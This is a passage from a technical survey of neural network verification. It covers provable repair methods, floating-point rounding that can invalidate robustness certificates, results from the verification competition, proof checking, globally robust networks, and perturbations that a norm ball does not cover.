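Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, objected that even the smallest edit of a layer can affect inputs anywhere. Their method, REASSURE, leaves every old weight alone and adds a small patch network to the output. It works on ReLU networks, in four steps:

1. Find the linear region around the failing input, which is the set of inputs that switch the same ReLUs on.
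2. Solve a linear program for a linear correction p that makes the output right throughout this region. Among all such corrections, choose the one whose largest value there is smallest.
3. Build a support function g that equals 1 on the region and falls to 0 a short way outside it.
4. Add ReLU(p + K·g − K) − ReLU(−p + K·g − K) to the output, where K is at least as large as p ever gets, ignoring its sign.

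Inside the region, g is 1 and the expression in step 4 equals p. Where g is 0, both ReLUs output 0 and the patch adds nothing. In between, the patch shrinks gradually to zero, so the repaired function has no jumps.

In the two-input example, suppose the patch covers the lower triangle of the square, where the worst margin is −0.5. A constant correction of p = 0.6 to the score of A is enough. With K = 0.6, the patch is 0.6·g, and g can fall to zero within 0.1 of the triangle. The corner (1.5, 0.5) now has a margin of 0.1, and the label A holds on the whole square. The point (2, 0.8) is well outside the patched region, so its margin stays at −0.1 and it keeps the label B. None of the weight edits above both corrected the square and kept this point's label.

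The result depends on restricting the patch to the square. The same ReLUs are on at (1.5, 0.5) and at (2, 0.8), so a patch for the full linear region would have flipped the second point too. The method treats every input in a region as having the same correct answer. This is often false in the huge regions of a tiny network, but a large network usually has much smaller regions.

Fu and Li prove that the patch always corrects the region, that one always exists, and that a steep enough patch never makes a neighbouring correct region incorrect. A later patch therefore cannot undo an earlier one, which retraining does not guarantee. They compared the accuracy of repaired networks:

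| Task | Before repair | Local patches | Two channels | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 misclassified digits | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| 50 photographs, AlexNet with ten classes | 83.1% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 66.9% |
| 87 regions of a simplified aircraft network | 97.9% | 97.8% | 85.6% | – |

They also removed all 100 of Goldberger's watermarks without any loss of accuracy, where the smallest weight change had left the network with 5%.

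The 100 digits in the first row came from the same 10,000-image test set that Fu and Li used to measure accuracy. Correcting 100 of those images raises accuracy by exactly one percentage point, which is the whole gain. The corrected digits also account for the gains in the results for 10, 20 and 50 digits. The patches therefore caused almost no drawdown, but there is also no sign of generalisation, since a patch that acts only near a failure can hardly help with failures elsewhere.

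The comparison may also slightly understate how well the two-channel method performs. For the digits, Fu and Li applied it to the first hidden layer, while Sotoudeh and Thakur had found that editing early layers often reduces accuracy more, at least on photographs. On the aircraft network, however, Fu and Li also tried the last layer and got worse results than with the first.

For AlexNet, which has about 60 million parameters, they attached the patch to a late hidden layer because a region in the space of raw pixels has too many sides. Such a patch acts on images that produce similar activations at that layer but may look quite different to a person, so the guarantee of locality no longer applies to the images themselves.

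Patches also make the network larger. In the aircraft test, each region added 66 parameters on average, so 87 regions added about 5,700 to a network that started with 3,000. The two-channel method doubles the number of parameters no matter how many failures it corrects.

### Keeping the original design

The two-channel method and REASSURE both produce a network with a different structure from the one the developer trained. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a program that changes only the values of the weights. The repaired network keeps the same layers and size, so software written for the old network can load it. APRNN gives a guarantee either for a finite list of points or for entire polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes that the user describes by listing their corners. In tests on digit, photograph and aircraft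 networks, the paper reports that APRNN was more efficient than both earlier methods, handled larger problems and generalised better.

*Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, extended architecture-preserving repair to transformers that classify images. The guarantee applies to the individual images in the repair set but not to slightly altered copies of them. Even so, it provides some kind of proof for a type of network that complete verifiers can barely handle.

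### From listed failures to local robustness

Repairing local robustness means correcting the label on a whole perturbation set, and for images none of these methods does that directly. For an MNIST digit, the ℓ∞ set is a box with 784 dimensions. Lines and slices cover almost none of it, and it has far too many corners to list. A REASSURE patch covers a full-dimensional region around a failure, but the box can contain an enormous number of such regions, and others may fail too. A ReLU network has finitely many regions, so one could in principle patch every failing one, but a verifier would have to find them one by one, and each patch would make the network larger and probably harder to verify.

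Researchers have mostly used attacks to measure how edits affect robustness. Usman and colleagues altered images with Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, at ε = 0.05. Their repair raised a digit classifier's accuracy on the altered images from 28.37% to 38.77%, but lowered its accuracy on normal digits from 97.87% to 94.73%. On colour photographs, accuracy under attack rose by 0.34 percentage points. These gains are small and might not appear under a different attack. Bastani and colleagues had found in 2016 that a network can improve against the attack used in its repair while hardly improving against another.

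Correcting ordinary errors can make a network less robust. In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested HUDD, which retrains a network on images similar to typical failures. HUDD was among the best methods for accuracy, but on MNIST it raised the success rate of attacks by about 7% in relative terms. Another method, Apricot, adjusts the weights by comparing the network with copies trained on parts of the data. On CIFAR-10 it cut the success rate of attacks by about two thirds, to 21%, but 5.4% of the test images went from being classified correctly to incorrectly.

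### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

You et al. ran their comparison because earlier tests of repair were hard to trust. Different groups had used different data, and some had repaired a network with images from the test set. The comparison covered five image classifiers, from a small digit network to DenseNet121 on ImageNet. For each classifier, separate images were used to repair the network, choose the best version and measure the result.

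Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network did best, raising accuracy by 0.17% on average in relative terms. Methods that change particular layers lowered it by 0.50%, and those that change particular neurons lowered it by 1.01%. All three kinds worked less well on larger models. No method both gave the best corrections and preserved robustness, fairness and previously correct answers.

The last of these properties should be measured separately, because drawdown is a difference between two accuracies and corrections can offset new errors. If a repair corrects the classification of 50 out of 1,000 images and causes errors on 50 others that were right, accuracy doesn't change. You et al. therefore also count how many test images go from right to wrong. They point out that a doctor who has learned where a diagnostic model tends to fail may not expect the new errors.

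These results do not necessarily contradict those of Fu and Li, because You and colleagues tested generalisation by scoring each method on failures that were not used for the repair. REASSURE fell into the seventh of eight groups for accuracy, although it was among the fastest methods. A local patch is meant to correct the listed failures and leave the rest of the network's behaviour alone, and it can do both without correcting any new failures. REASSURE also needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, and limits of this kind prevented You and colleagues from using it on two of the five datasets.

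The study provides little evidence about provable repair as a whole. You and colleagues found 36 methods in the literature and tested 16, dropping 19 because they could not obtain, reproduce or adapt them. The untested methods include the two-channel method, APRNN, NNrepair and SpecRepair. For a developer who mainly wants a more accurate classifier, the evidence favours retraining or fine-tuning. An edit with a proof makes more sense when particular failures must disappear and the rest of the network's behaviour must not change.

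### How hard repair is in general

Verifying a network means deciding whether some input breaks the requirement. Repairing it over a whole region is harder, because it means deciding whether there are weights for which no input does. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studies a version of the repair problem in which at most k weights may change, and shows that its difficulty depends on which values these weights can take.

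If the new weights must come from a finite grid, such as multiples of 1/256, the problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, meaning that one could solve it by guessing the right weights and checking them with a single call to a complete verifier. If the weights can be any real numbers, the problem is in a different class, ∃∀ℝ, which deals with polynomial equations and inequalities. Polynomials arise because the weights are unknown too. In the two-input classifier, the term w·(x₁ − x₂) is linear in the input when w is fixed, but it multiplies one unknown by another when w must also be found. In a deep network, such products build up from layer to layer, and a mixed-integer linear program of the kind that Tjeng and colleagues used cannot express them directly.

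Both results are upper limits on the difficulty of repair. Wurm only conjectures that repair is as hard as the hardest problems in these classes. The results don't conflict with the fast linear programs above, because those solve easier problems. Sotoudeh and Thakur fix in advance which ReLUs are on, and the number of corners they have to list can still grow exponentially.

Some programs search over continuous weights and then round the answer to values that a computer can store. Rounding changes the problem being solved, and Wurm argues that a tool should make clear which of the two problems it solves.

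A repair proved correct for continuous weights can fail when the hardware rounds them, as the two-input classifier shows. Suppose A must hold on the square with ε = 0.5 and the point (2, 0.5) must keep the label B. The first condition requires w < 1.5, and the second requires w > 4/3. A continuous search could return w = 1.4, with a valid proof. If the hardware stores weights only in steps of 0.25, the nearest value is 1.5, which produces a tie at the corner of the square. The next value down is 1.25, which changes the label of (2, 0.5) to A. No stored value of w satisfies both conditions, so this hardware cannot implement the repair.

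If a solver proves that no real-valued weights work, then no rounded weights can work either, because every rounded value is also a real number. If it does find weights that work, the verifier must check them again after rounding, using the values that the computer will actually store.

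## Certificates that do not hold for the running program, from 2020

Rounding can invalidate a certificate just as it can spoil a repair. A certificate is false if the verifier returned "proved" but the classifier on the user's computer changes its label somewhere in the perturbation set. There are three possible causes:

- The verifier has a bug, so its "proved" does not mean what it should.
- The verifier rounds its own calculations. Its lower bound on the margin may then come out slightly too high, and a minimum just below zero can look positive.
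- The verifier analyses one function and the computer runs another. Almost all verifiers treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, whereas the deployed network computes with rounded numbers.

If a bug makes a verifier misread its specification file, the verifier can produce a flawless proof of the wrong statement. The verification competition long used a specification format without a well-defined grammar. Ladner and colleagues report that every team had to write its own program to read the format, and that these programs differed subtly in what they accepted. In 2026 the competition introduced a new version of the format with a formal grammar and ready-made reading programs in several languages.

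Interval methods have a standard way to handle rounding inside the verifier: they round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The intervals become slightly wider but still contain the exact values. Rounding is harder to handle in verifiers that pass the problem to a general-purpose optimiser because, as Szász and colleagues note, such solvers may use heuristics that break soundness.

### Rounding and the order of additions

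Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits of each number. It can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that only every second one. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. Double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, gives the correct answer, 1. If this were the margin of a classifier, the label would hold in double precision, but single precision would produce a tie.

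The order of the additions matters too. Adding the same three numbers in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in single precision, because the two large numbers cancel before any rounding. In exact arithmetic, both orders give 1.

Every unit in a network adds up many products, 784 of them if it reads a whole MNIST digit. A graphics processor divides such a sum among many small processors working in parallel, then combines their partial results. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes together, and can even vary from one run to the next. The same weights and image can therefore produce slightly different scores on two machines, or on one machine at different times.

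In 2025 Szász and colleagues proved that bounds on a classifier's output in exact real arithmetic may not hold for the deployed program. Their theorem covers hardware that rounds in the standard way and may add numbers in any order. For any such hardware, there is a sum for which interval arithmetic, carried out in one order, gives bounds that exclude a result the hardware can produce by adding in another order.

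With the three numbers above, a verifier that computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right never has to round, so its interval contains only 1. Hardware that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ returns 0, which lies outside the interval. The interval is correct for the real-number function, and exact arithmetic would have given the same one. If the verifier had used the hardware's order and rounded outwards, it would have obtained the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

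Tighter methods have the same problem. For a plain sum of fixed numbers, the linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic. Zonotope methods produce slightly wider intervals, but Szász and colleagues proved that these can also miss a result.

If the hardware always adds in one known order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding, and its bounds will hold for the deployed network. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the one that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues show that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce that order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

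### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the effect with a certifier written by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier has been formally proved correct and computes with exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

The certifier uses growth rates, as did the proof method that Szegedy and colleagues sketched in 2013. For each rival class, it uses an upper limit, L, on how much the winning class's lead over that class can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. The certifier certifies the input if each lead is greater than the corresponding L·ε. Since L must hold across the whole input space, it usually overstates how far the lead can fall near a particular image. Murray wanted to know whether this overestimate is large enough to offset the rounding errors.

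It isn't always enough. Murray took classifiers for digits, clothing and small colour photographs and searched for images very close to a decision boundary. For each of the three networks, the search in single precision stopped after finding 30 certified images with a differently classified image inside the certified radius. The radii depended on the number format:

| Format of the network's numbers | Radii of the false certificates (ℓ2) |
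|---|---|
| Half precision, 16 bits | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| Single precision, 32 bits | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| Double precision, 64 bits | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The usual radii for these networks are 0.3 for digits, 0.25 for clothing and 0.141 for photographs. Murray also searched around ordinary test images at these radii, in single precision, and considered only images that a standard 8-bit file can store. This search found no false certificates. An attack like this can't prove that there are none, but the result is plausible because most test images pass the check by a margin much larger than the rounding errors.

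For ordinary networks in single precision, rounding seems to be a risk mainly for certificates that succeed by a small margin. Complete verifiers are more vulnerable than this certifier because they compute the exact minimum, with no slack. Shorter number formats also increase the risk. The largest radius in half precision, 0.009, is no longer negligible compared with 0.141, and some hardware now uses formats with only 8 bits.

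This reassurance doesn't extend to networks from an untrusted supplier. Researchers have built networks to mislead verifiers, and every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested gave false certificates for some of them.

Rounding also causes a problem for smoothing. The theorem behind its certificates assumes noise from an exact normal distribution, so that the noisy copies of two neighbouring images have the same distribution except for a shift. A computer draws its noise from a finite list of numbers and rounds again when it adds the noise to a pixel. The two distributions then match only approximately, and the permitted error of 0.001 does not cover this mismatch. Rounding inside the base classifier matters less, since the theorem allows any base classifier. However, the user has to run the same classifier that produced the certificate, and different hardware may round differently, which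 would make it a different classifier.

### Test problems with known answers

A false "proved" is hard to notice because usually nobody knows the right answer. When two tools' results conflict in the verification competition, the tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the other tool's "proved" counts as wrong. If no tool finds a counterexample, a wrong "proved" earns the same points as a correct one.

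Two of the competition's benchmarks address this with problems whose answers their designers know in advance. Every problem in SoundnessBench has a counterexample that the designers hid where standard attacks have difficulty finding it, so any "proved" result probably indicates a bug. SAT ReLU, the set of 100 logic puzzles that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved completely in 2025, has 50 problems with each answer, so a tool cannot do well by always giving the same one.

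Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, explain how to construct such puzzles. To make a solvable puzzle, they choose the solution first and then add random clauses that it satisfies. To make an unsolvable one, they start with a contradiction, "x₁ is true and x₁ is false", and repeatedly replace a clause c with two longer ones, "c or x₂" and "c or not x₂". The two new clauses together mean the same as c, so the puzzle stays unsolvable while the contradiction becomes harder to see.

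The translation of a logic puzzle into a network problem must also be correct. The Reluplex paper's condition for restricting inputs to 0 or 1 is faulty, so a puzzle with no solution in logic could have one as a network problem, and the supposedly known answer would be wrong. Manino and colleagues instead use x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which, for x from 0 to 1, holds only at 0 and 1.

Developers can also look for bugs in a verifier without knowing the correct verdict. ACT, a verifier that entered the competition in 2026, runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the results lie within the bounds it has computed. A result outside the bounds reveals an error in the verifier, even if its verdict is correct.

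Such tests are becoming more important as AI tools write more of the verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, is "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI tool writes with little line-by-line human review. According to its description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

### Wrong verdicts in the 2025 competition

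The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. A tool that can't settle a problem scores higher on average by returning "unknown", which earns zero, unless its guess would be right more than 15 times in 16. But the total score for a benchmark can't fall below zero, which limits the penalty. On the logic puzzles, SobolBox gave 10 correct and 33 wrong answers, for a total of −4,850 points, which the organisers recorded as 0.

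The organisers counted errors in two ways. The strict count accepted a counterexample only if the network violated the specification when they reran it on their own machine. The tolerant count also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by at most one millionth. Kaulen and colleagues introduced the tolerant count because some counterexamples violated the specification on one machine but not on another, which they had not encountered in earlier competitions.

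| Tool | Wrong results, strict count | Wrong results, tolerant count | Source of the additional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | sentence classifiers |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | indoor objects |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |

The figures cover the main track and include cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. But the additional errors in the tolerant count are all "proved" verdicts that had counted as correct under the strict rule.

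On SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT returned "proved" for 12 of the 50 problems and CORA for 18, although the designers had planted a counterexample in every one. The organisers gave both tools full points for these verdicts under the strict rule, but both had negative totals under the tolerant rule. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team had designed the benchmark.

These numbers don't identify the cause of each error. A wrong "proved" on SoundnessBench may come from a bug, which the benchmark was designed to expose. But if a counterexample violates the specification by less than a rounding error, the real-number function may not violate it, and the proof could be correct for that function. SobolBox doesn't claim soundness, so its errors are neither bugs nor rounding errors. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only a statistical guarantee, which may explain its 19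 errors on CIFAR-100. If so, the mistake would be reporting a statistical result as a plain "proved", without its confidence.

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no errors in either count, but this is also limited evidence that their results are correct, because outside the benchmarks with known answers, an error is counted only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

For 2026 the organisers changed the rule again. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance can make a requirement that holds appear violated, so that two contradictory verdicts both count as correct. Under the new rule, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted set. The organisers then run the network on that input with one fixed version of the software, on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics processor. If the output violates the specification even without a tolerance, the counterexample earns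 points and any "proved" for the same problem counts as wrong. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but doesn't make another tool's "proved" count as wrong.

Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. Fixing the software makes the results repeatable, but that software also computes with rounded numbers, so borderline counterexamples may still be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

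### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier already supplies a counterexample when its verdict is "violated", and it could also supply a proof when it finds that the property holds. A much smaller program could then check the proof, and users would have to trust only that program.

The two-input classifier from the first section shows what such a proof might contain. Its margin for class A is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, and at ε = 0.3 around (1, 1) each coordinate lies between 0.7 and 1.3. The proof has three lines:

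1. x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.4, so the first ReLU is always on.
2. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Use x₁ ≥ 0.7 once and x₂ ≥ 0.7 once. The margin is at least 0.9.
3. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5. Use x₁ ≤ 1.3 once and x₂ ≥ 0.7 three times. The margin is at least 0.3.

The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole square, that each formula follows from the network's weights, and that the sums are right. It can do the sums with exact fractions. Verifiers are complicated because they have to search for the split and the multipliers, such as the 3 in the last line, but the checker does not need to do this search. If a bug or a rounding error in the verifier produces a faulty proof, a correct checker rejects it.

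The verifier has to record every case, and the checker has to go through them all. The length of a proof therefore depends more on how often the verifier had to split the problem into cases than on the number of weights.

Kaulen and colleagues see requiring proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal. The 2026 rules still awarded points without proofs, so the competition provides no figures for how large a network proof checking can handle. A checked proof would also apply only to the network as computed in exact real-number arithmetic, unless the proof covered the rounding in the deployed network.

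### Certifiers with a proof of their own

One can prove once that the certifier's program is correct, instead of checking every result. This is feasible for a certifier like the one by Tobler and colleagues because its check is short. A complete verifier with branch-and-bound search and GPU code is a much larger program.

As the false certificates above show, proving the certifier correct does not account for rounding in the network. Murray therefore extended the method to the deployed network. A larger L would not work, since rounding can move a score by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. No value of L can cover such a jump between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray keeps the original L and adds a separate allowance for rounding. In outline, the check becomes:

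lead of the winning class > L·ε + allowance for rounding.

The allowance has to cover every input in the perturbation set, not just the one being certified. Murray calculates the allowance layer by layer, after ruling out overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the format. The method also needs a measure of how much each layer can stretch its input. Tobler's program calculated this with exact fractions, which is extremely slow for larger networks. Murray's program uses double precision and tracks the rounding error. This is orders of magnitude faster and never underestimates the stretch.

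The stricter check certifies fewer inputs, but the drop was small for every network except the CIFAR-10 one. Running that network in double precision before deployment gave a tighter allowance and recovered most of the lost certificates. Each check takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and Murray certified a complete test set of 500,000 inputs for one task.

ERAN, another public verifier, also allows for rounding. Its version for graphics processors allowed for so much rounding error that it proved almost nothing in single precision on four of the five image networks. Even when Murray modified it to allow for less rounding than it should, it lost most of its certificates on three of them.

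Murray's method applies to a fairly narrow class of networks. The tests used fully connected networks for small images and tabular data. The theory requires hardware that rounds every operation in the standard way and activation functions that the computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU but not the sigmoid. Related certifiers handle models with billions of parameters, but they don't guarantee that their certificates hold for the deployed network.

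The certifier used in the experiments could also have bugs, because it is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified only the theory, from a short list of standard assumptions. Murray used generative AI to develop both the proofs and the Python program. Rocq checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so a reader mainly has to examine the definitions, assumptions and final theorems. The Python program needs ordinary testing and review.

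### Analysing the code itself

The most direct approach is to verify the program that runs, with its actual number formats and operations, because a proof about real-number functions can miss the effects of rounding. For example, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows over the real numbers, but Manino and colleagues show that it can decrease in single precision. At x = 15, the result is 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286, it is about 0.93749994, because the computer rounds the denominator up.

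Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems with neural network code written in C. The problems range from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The stated property holds in 450 of them and fails in the other 462. For functions of a single number, the team established the right answer by trying every possible 32-bit input. They constructed many of the other problems so that they knew the answer in advance.

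On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and the single layers in the tests had at most ten inputs. The test problems included networks of 170,000 parameters, but the tools could not reliably check networks of that size. By comparison, the best verifiers that treat a network as a function on real numbers settle many questions about image classifiers with a few million parameters.

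Part of the difficulty is that the C standard doesn't specify exactly how to round functions such as the exponential. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers explicit code for these functions, but the results hardly improved. Better test problems do seem to lead to better verifiers. Most verifiers improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the team released an earlier version of the benchmark, although the expanded version of late 2025 had a more moderate effect.

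Developers can also make the deployed network easier to analyse. Szász and colleagues expect any verifier that is sound for deployed networks to need strong assumptions about the hardware and software. One option is to deploy the network on a system that always adds in the same order, which may sacrifice some of the speed of parallel processing. Another is to use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a small step. Its rounding errors have known limits, so a verifier can include them in its bounds.

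## What certificates for sampled inputs say about the classifier, from 2021

Even a certificate that holds for the deployed network covers only one known input and its perturbation set, but users care about unseen inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, explain that collecting more certificates doesn't solve this, because the space of images has too many dimensions to cover with finitely many perturbation sets, and robustness around some inputs doesn't imply robustness around others. For an MNIST digit, the ℓ∞ set with ε = 0.1 fills at most one part in 10⁵⁴⁸ of the space of possible images. One can still treat the certificates as a random sample and estimate the rate of robustness, or try to prove something about every input at once.

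### From 1,000 test inputs to the next one

Suppose an analyst draws 1,000 labelled images at random and runs an attack and a verifier on each:

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Correct label, proved robust | 620 |
| Wrong label, or a counterexample found | 300 |
| Correct label, robustness undecided | 80 |

Robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies both correctly and robustly, therefore lies between 62% and 70% on this sample.

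Another sample would give slightly different numbers. The usual 95% interval for a share p measured on n images is p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 62% ± 3 points here, so the verifier would certify about 59% to 65% of all images of the same kind. The interval for robust accuracy is wider, about 59% to 73%, because it has to allow for the undecided images. Its lower end is calculated from the 620 proofs and its upper end from the 700 images without a known failure. Testing 10,000 images would cut the sampling error to about one point, but the verifier would still leave about 8% of the images undecided.

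The interval is valid only for images drawn in the same way as the test images. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, one traffic-sign network classifies 96.45% of German signs correctly, 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese signs, even though the designers had removed the classes that don't occur in the German data. Certified accuracy cannot exceed these clean accuracies, so if a verifier had certified 90% of the German signs, that figure could not hold for the Chinese ones.

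An attacker who can decide which image to alter will pick one from the 38% without a certificate rather than choose at random. The average can also hide a weak group. If ten of the 1,000 images show a rare class and eight of them have certificates, the 95% interval for that class runs from 44% to 97%. Even if all 1,000 images had certificates, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 inputs in a million.

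### Refusing to answer near a boundary

A guarantee for every input cannot simply require that small changes never alter the label, because some inputs lie next to a decision boundary. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) says this property "hardly ever happens at all". There would have to be a strip of width ε between regions with different labels where either label is acceptable.

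*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) creates such a strip by letting the network reject an input. In the paper, a network is globally robust if, for every pair of inputs at most ε apart, it gives both the same label or rejects at least one.

Their networks, called GloRo Nets, have the same built-in check as the certifier that Murray tested for rounding errors. The network returns a label only if the winning class's lead over each rival is greater than L·ε, where L is an upper bound on how fast that lead can change. Otherwise it rejects the input. Every label therefore comes with a proof of local robustness at radius ε, at least in exact arithmetic. Two inputs with different labels must also be more than 2ε apart, because if they were 2ε apart or less, their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need both labels.

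In the two-input classifier from the first section, the lead changes by at most √10, or about 3.16, per unit of ℓ2 distance. With ε = 0.3, the network would answer only where the lead is above 0.95. At (1, 1) the lead is 1.5, which guarantees the label out to a distance of 0.474, exactly the distance to the nearest point of class B. At (0, 2) the lead and the guaranteed distance are the same, but the nearest point of class B is 1.06 away. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, describes the certificate as a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

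The bound is useless on an ordinary network. For a CIFAR-10 network trained in the normal way, the upper limit on the growth rate was on the order of ten million. Leino and colleagues therefore include the rejection option in training and count every rejection as a mistake, which lowers the growth rate. The limit for their CIFAR-10 network was 15.8. They also prove that if some network can certify a finite set of inputs using a separate, smaller L around each one, then another classifier can certify the same inputs with a single L for the whole input space, though training may not find that classifier.

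The table compares GloRo Nets with the best of the earlier deterministic methods in their tests. Clean accuracy is measured without rejection.

| Data | ε (ℓ2) | Ordinary training, clean | GloRo, clean | GloRo, certified | Best earlier method, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
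| TinyImageNet | 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

An ℓ2 distance of 36/255 is small because it allows a change of 36 brightness levels in a single pixel value, or of less than one level in every value. The CIFAR-10 network had six convolutional and two fully connected layers. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds, whereas randomized smoothing took about ten hours and certified 64.2%. A GloRo Net can therefore check each new input as it arrives.

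The global guarantee doesn't determine how often the network will answer, since a network that rejected every input would satisfy it. On CIFAR-10, the rule rejects 18.6% of the test images even though the network classified them correctly. Predicting that rate for future images again requires a random sample, with all the conditions above.

### How large a margin is large enough

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for a similar threshold in networks that nobody has trained for the purpose. They fix a class c and a set of permitted changes, and call the network δ-globally robust if, for every possible input x:

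if the margin of class c at x is at least δ, no permitted change to x alters the label.

A large δ makes this easy to satisfy because it excludes most inputs. The aim is therefore to find the smallest δ that satisfies it, called the minimal globally robust bound.

Suppose each coordinate in the two-input classifier can move by up to 0.3. The margin of A can then fall by at most 1.2, and at some inputs it does fall that far, so the bound is 1.2. If both coordinates must move by the same amount, as when an image gets darker, the largest fall, and therefore the bound, is only 0.6.

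Their program, VHAGaR, computes lower and upper limits on the bound. If an attack changes the label of an input with a margin of 0.9, the bound must be above 0.9. A mixed-integer program, similar to the one Tjeng and colleagues used, gives a proved upper limit. The search is harder than for local robustness because the program has to look for both an image and a change to it.

The tests used fully connected and convolutional classifiers for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. After three hours, the average gap between VHAGaR's two limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, a general-purpose verifier. One test was to find how confidently a network could recognise a 2 and still mistake it for a 3 after a 3 by 3 square in the middle of the digit was blacked out. VHAGaR found the exact bound, while Marabou's limits were 86.6 apart.

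Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also searched a dataset's images for confident failures, and the lower limits they found were on average 9.2 times smaller than VHAGaR's. Sampling can thus badly underestimate how confident a network can be about an input and still be easy to fool. But part of the difference may come from meaningless inputs. VHAGaR searches all possible images, including pure noise, because nobody has a formal description of the meaningful ones. VHAGaR's bound is therefore safe for real photographs but may be much stricter than necessary for them.

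Using such a bound on a running system raises a further difficulty, because the system receives an image only after any change has happened. This doesn't matter for a norm ball, since if the observed image has a large enough margin, every image within ε has the same label, including the original. But a blacked-out square can't be undone, so a large margin on the observed image shows that blacking out the square again wouldn't change the label, but not that the original had the same label.

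### Changes that a norm ball leaves out

Most of the certificates in earlier sections cover norm balls, but many ordinary changes don't fit into a small one. Shifting a white digit on a black background by one pixel can change pixels at its edge from 0 to 1. The smallest ℓ∞ ball around the original that includes the shifted digit then contains every possible image. By contrast, there are only 49 ways to shift an image by up to three whole pixels in each direction, so one can run the network on all of them.

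A norm ball can also be too strict a test because it can include changes that cannot occur. In the two-input classifier, the label at (1, 1) holds throughout the square only for ε below 0.375. If both coordinates must change together, the label holds for every change smaller than 0.75.

The traffic-sign benchmark in the competition illustrates the mismatch. Ladner and colleagues list perspective, shade, faded colours and lighting among the difficulties of the German images. But the benchmark's 45 specifications cover only ℓ∞ balls with a radius of up to 15 brightness levels around three images for each network.

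Another benchmark, MetaRoom, covers camera motion. Its designers used a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate what a camera would see as it moves forwards or turns. They found the range of each pixel's values over the permitted movement and gave the verifier the box of all images whose pixels stay within these ranges. A proof for the box covers every camera position in the permitted movement. But the images the camera can see form only a curve through a space of 5,376 pixel values, so no camera position produces most of the images in the box, and a counterexample may be one of these. The permitted movements are also tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, and a robot's camera moves much further between two frames.

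When no simple formula describes a change, researchers can train a generator to produce it. In the competition's distribution-shift benchmark, a generator network takes a digit and a short code and produces a slanted version of the digit. The verifier analyses the generator and classifier as one network, for all codes within a ball. The proof covers every image the generator makes from those codes, but someone still has to compare these images with real slanted handwriting to check that they look alike.

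### Which sentences a box contains

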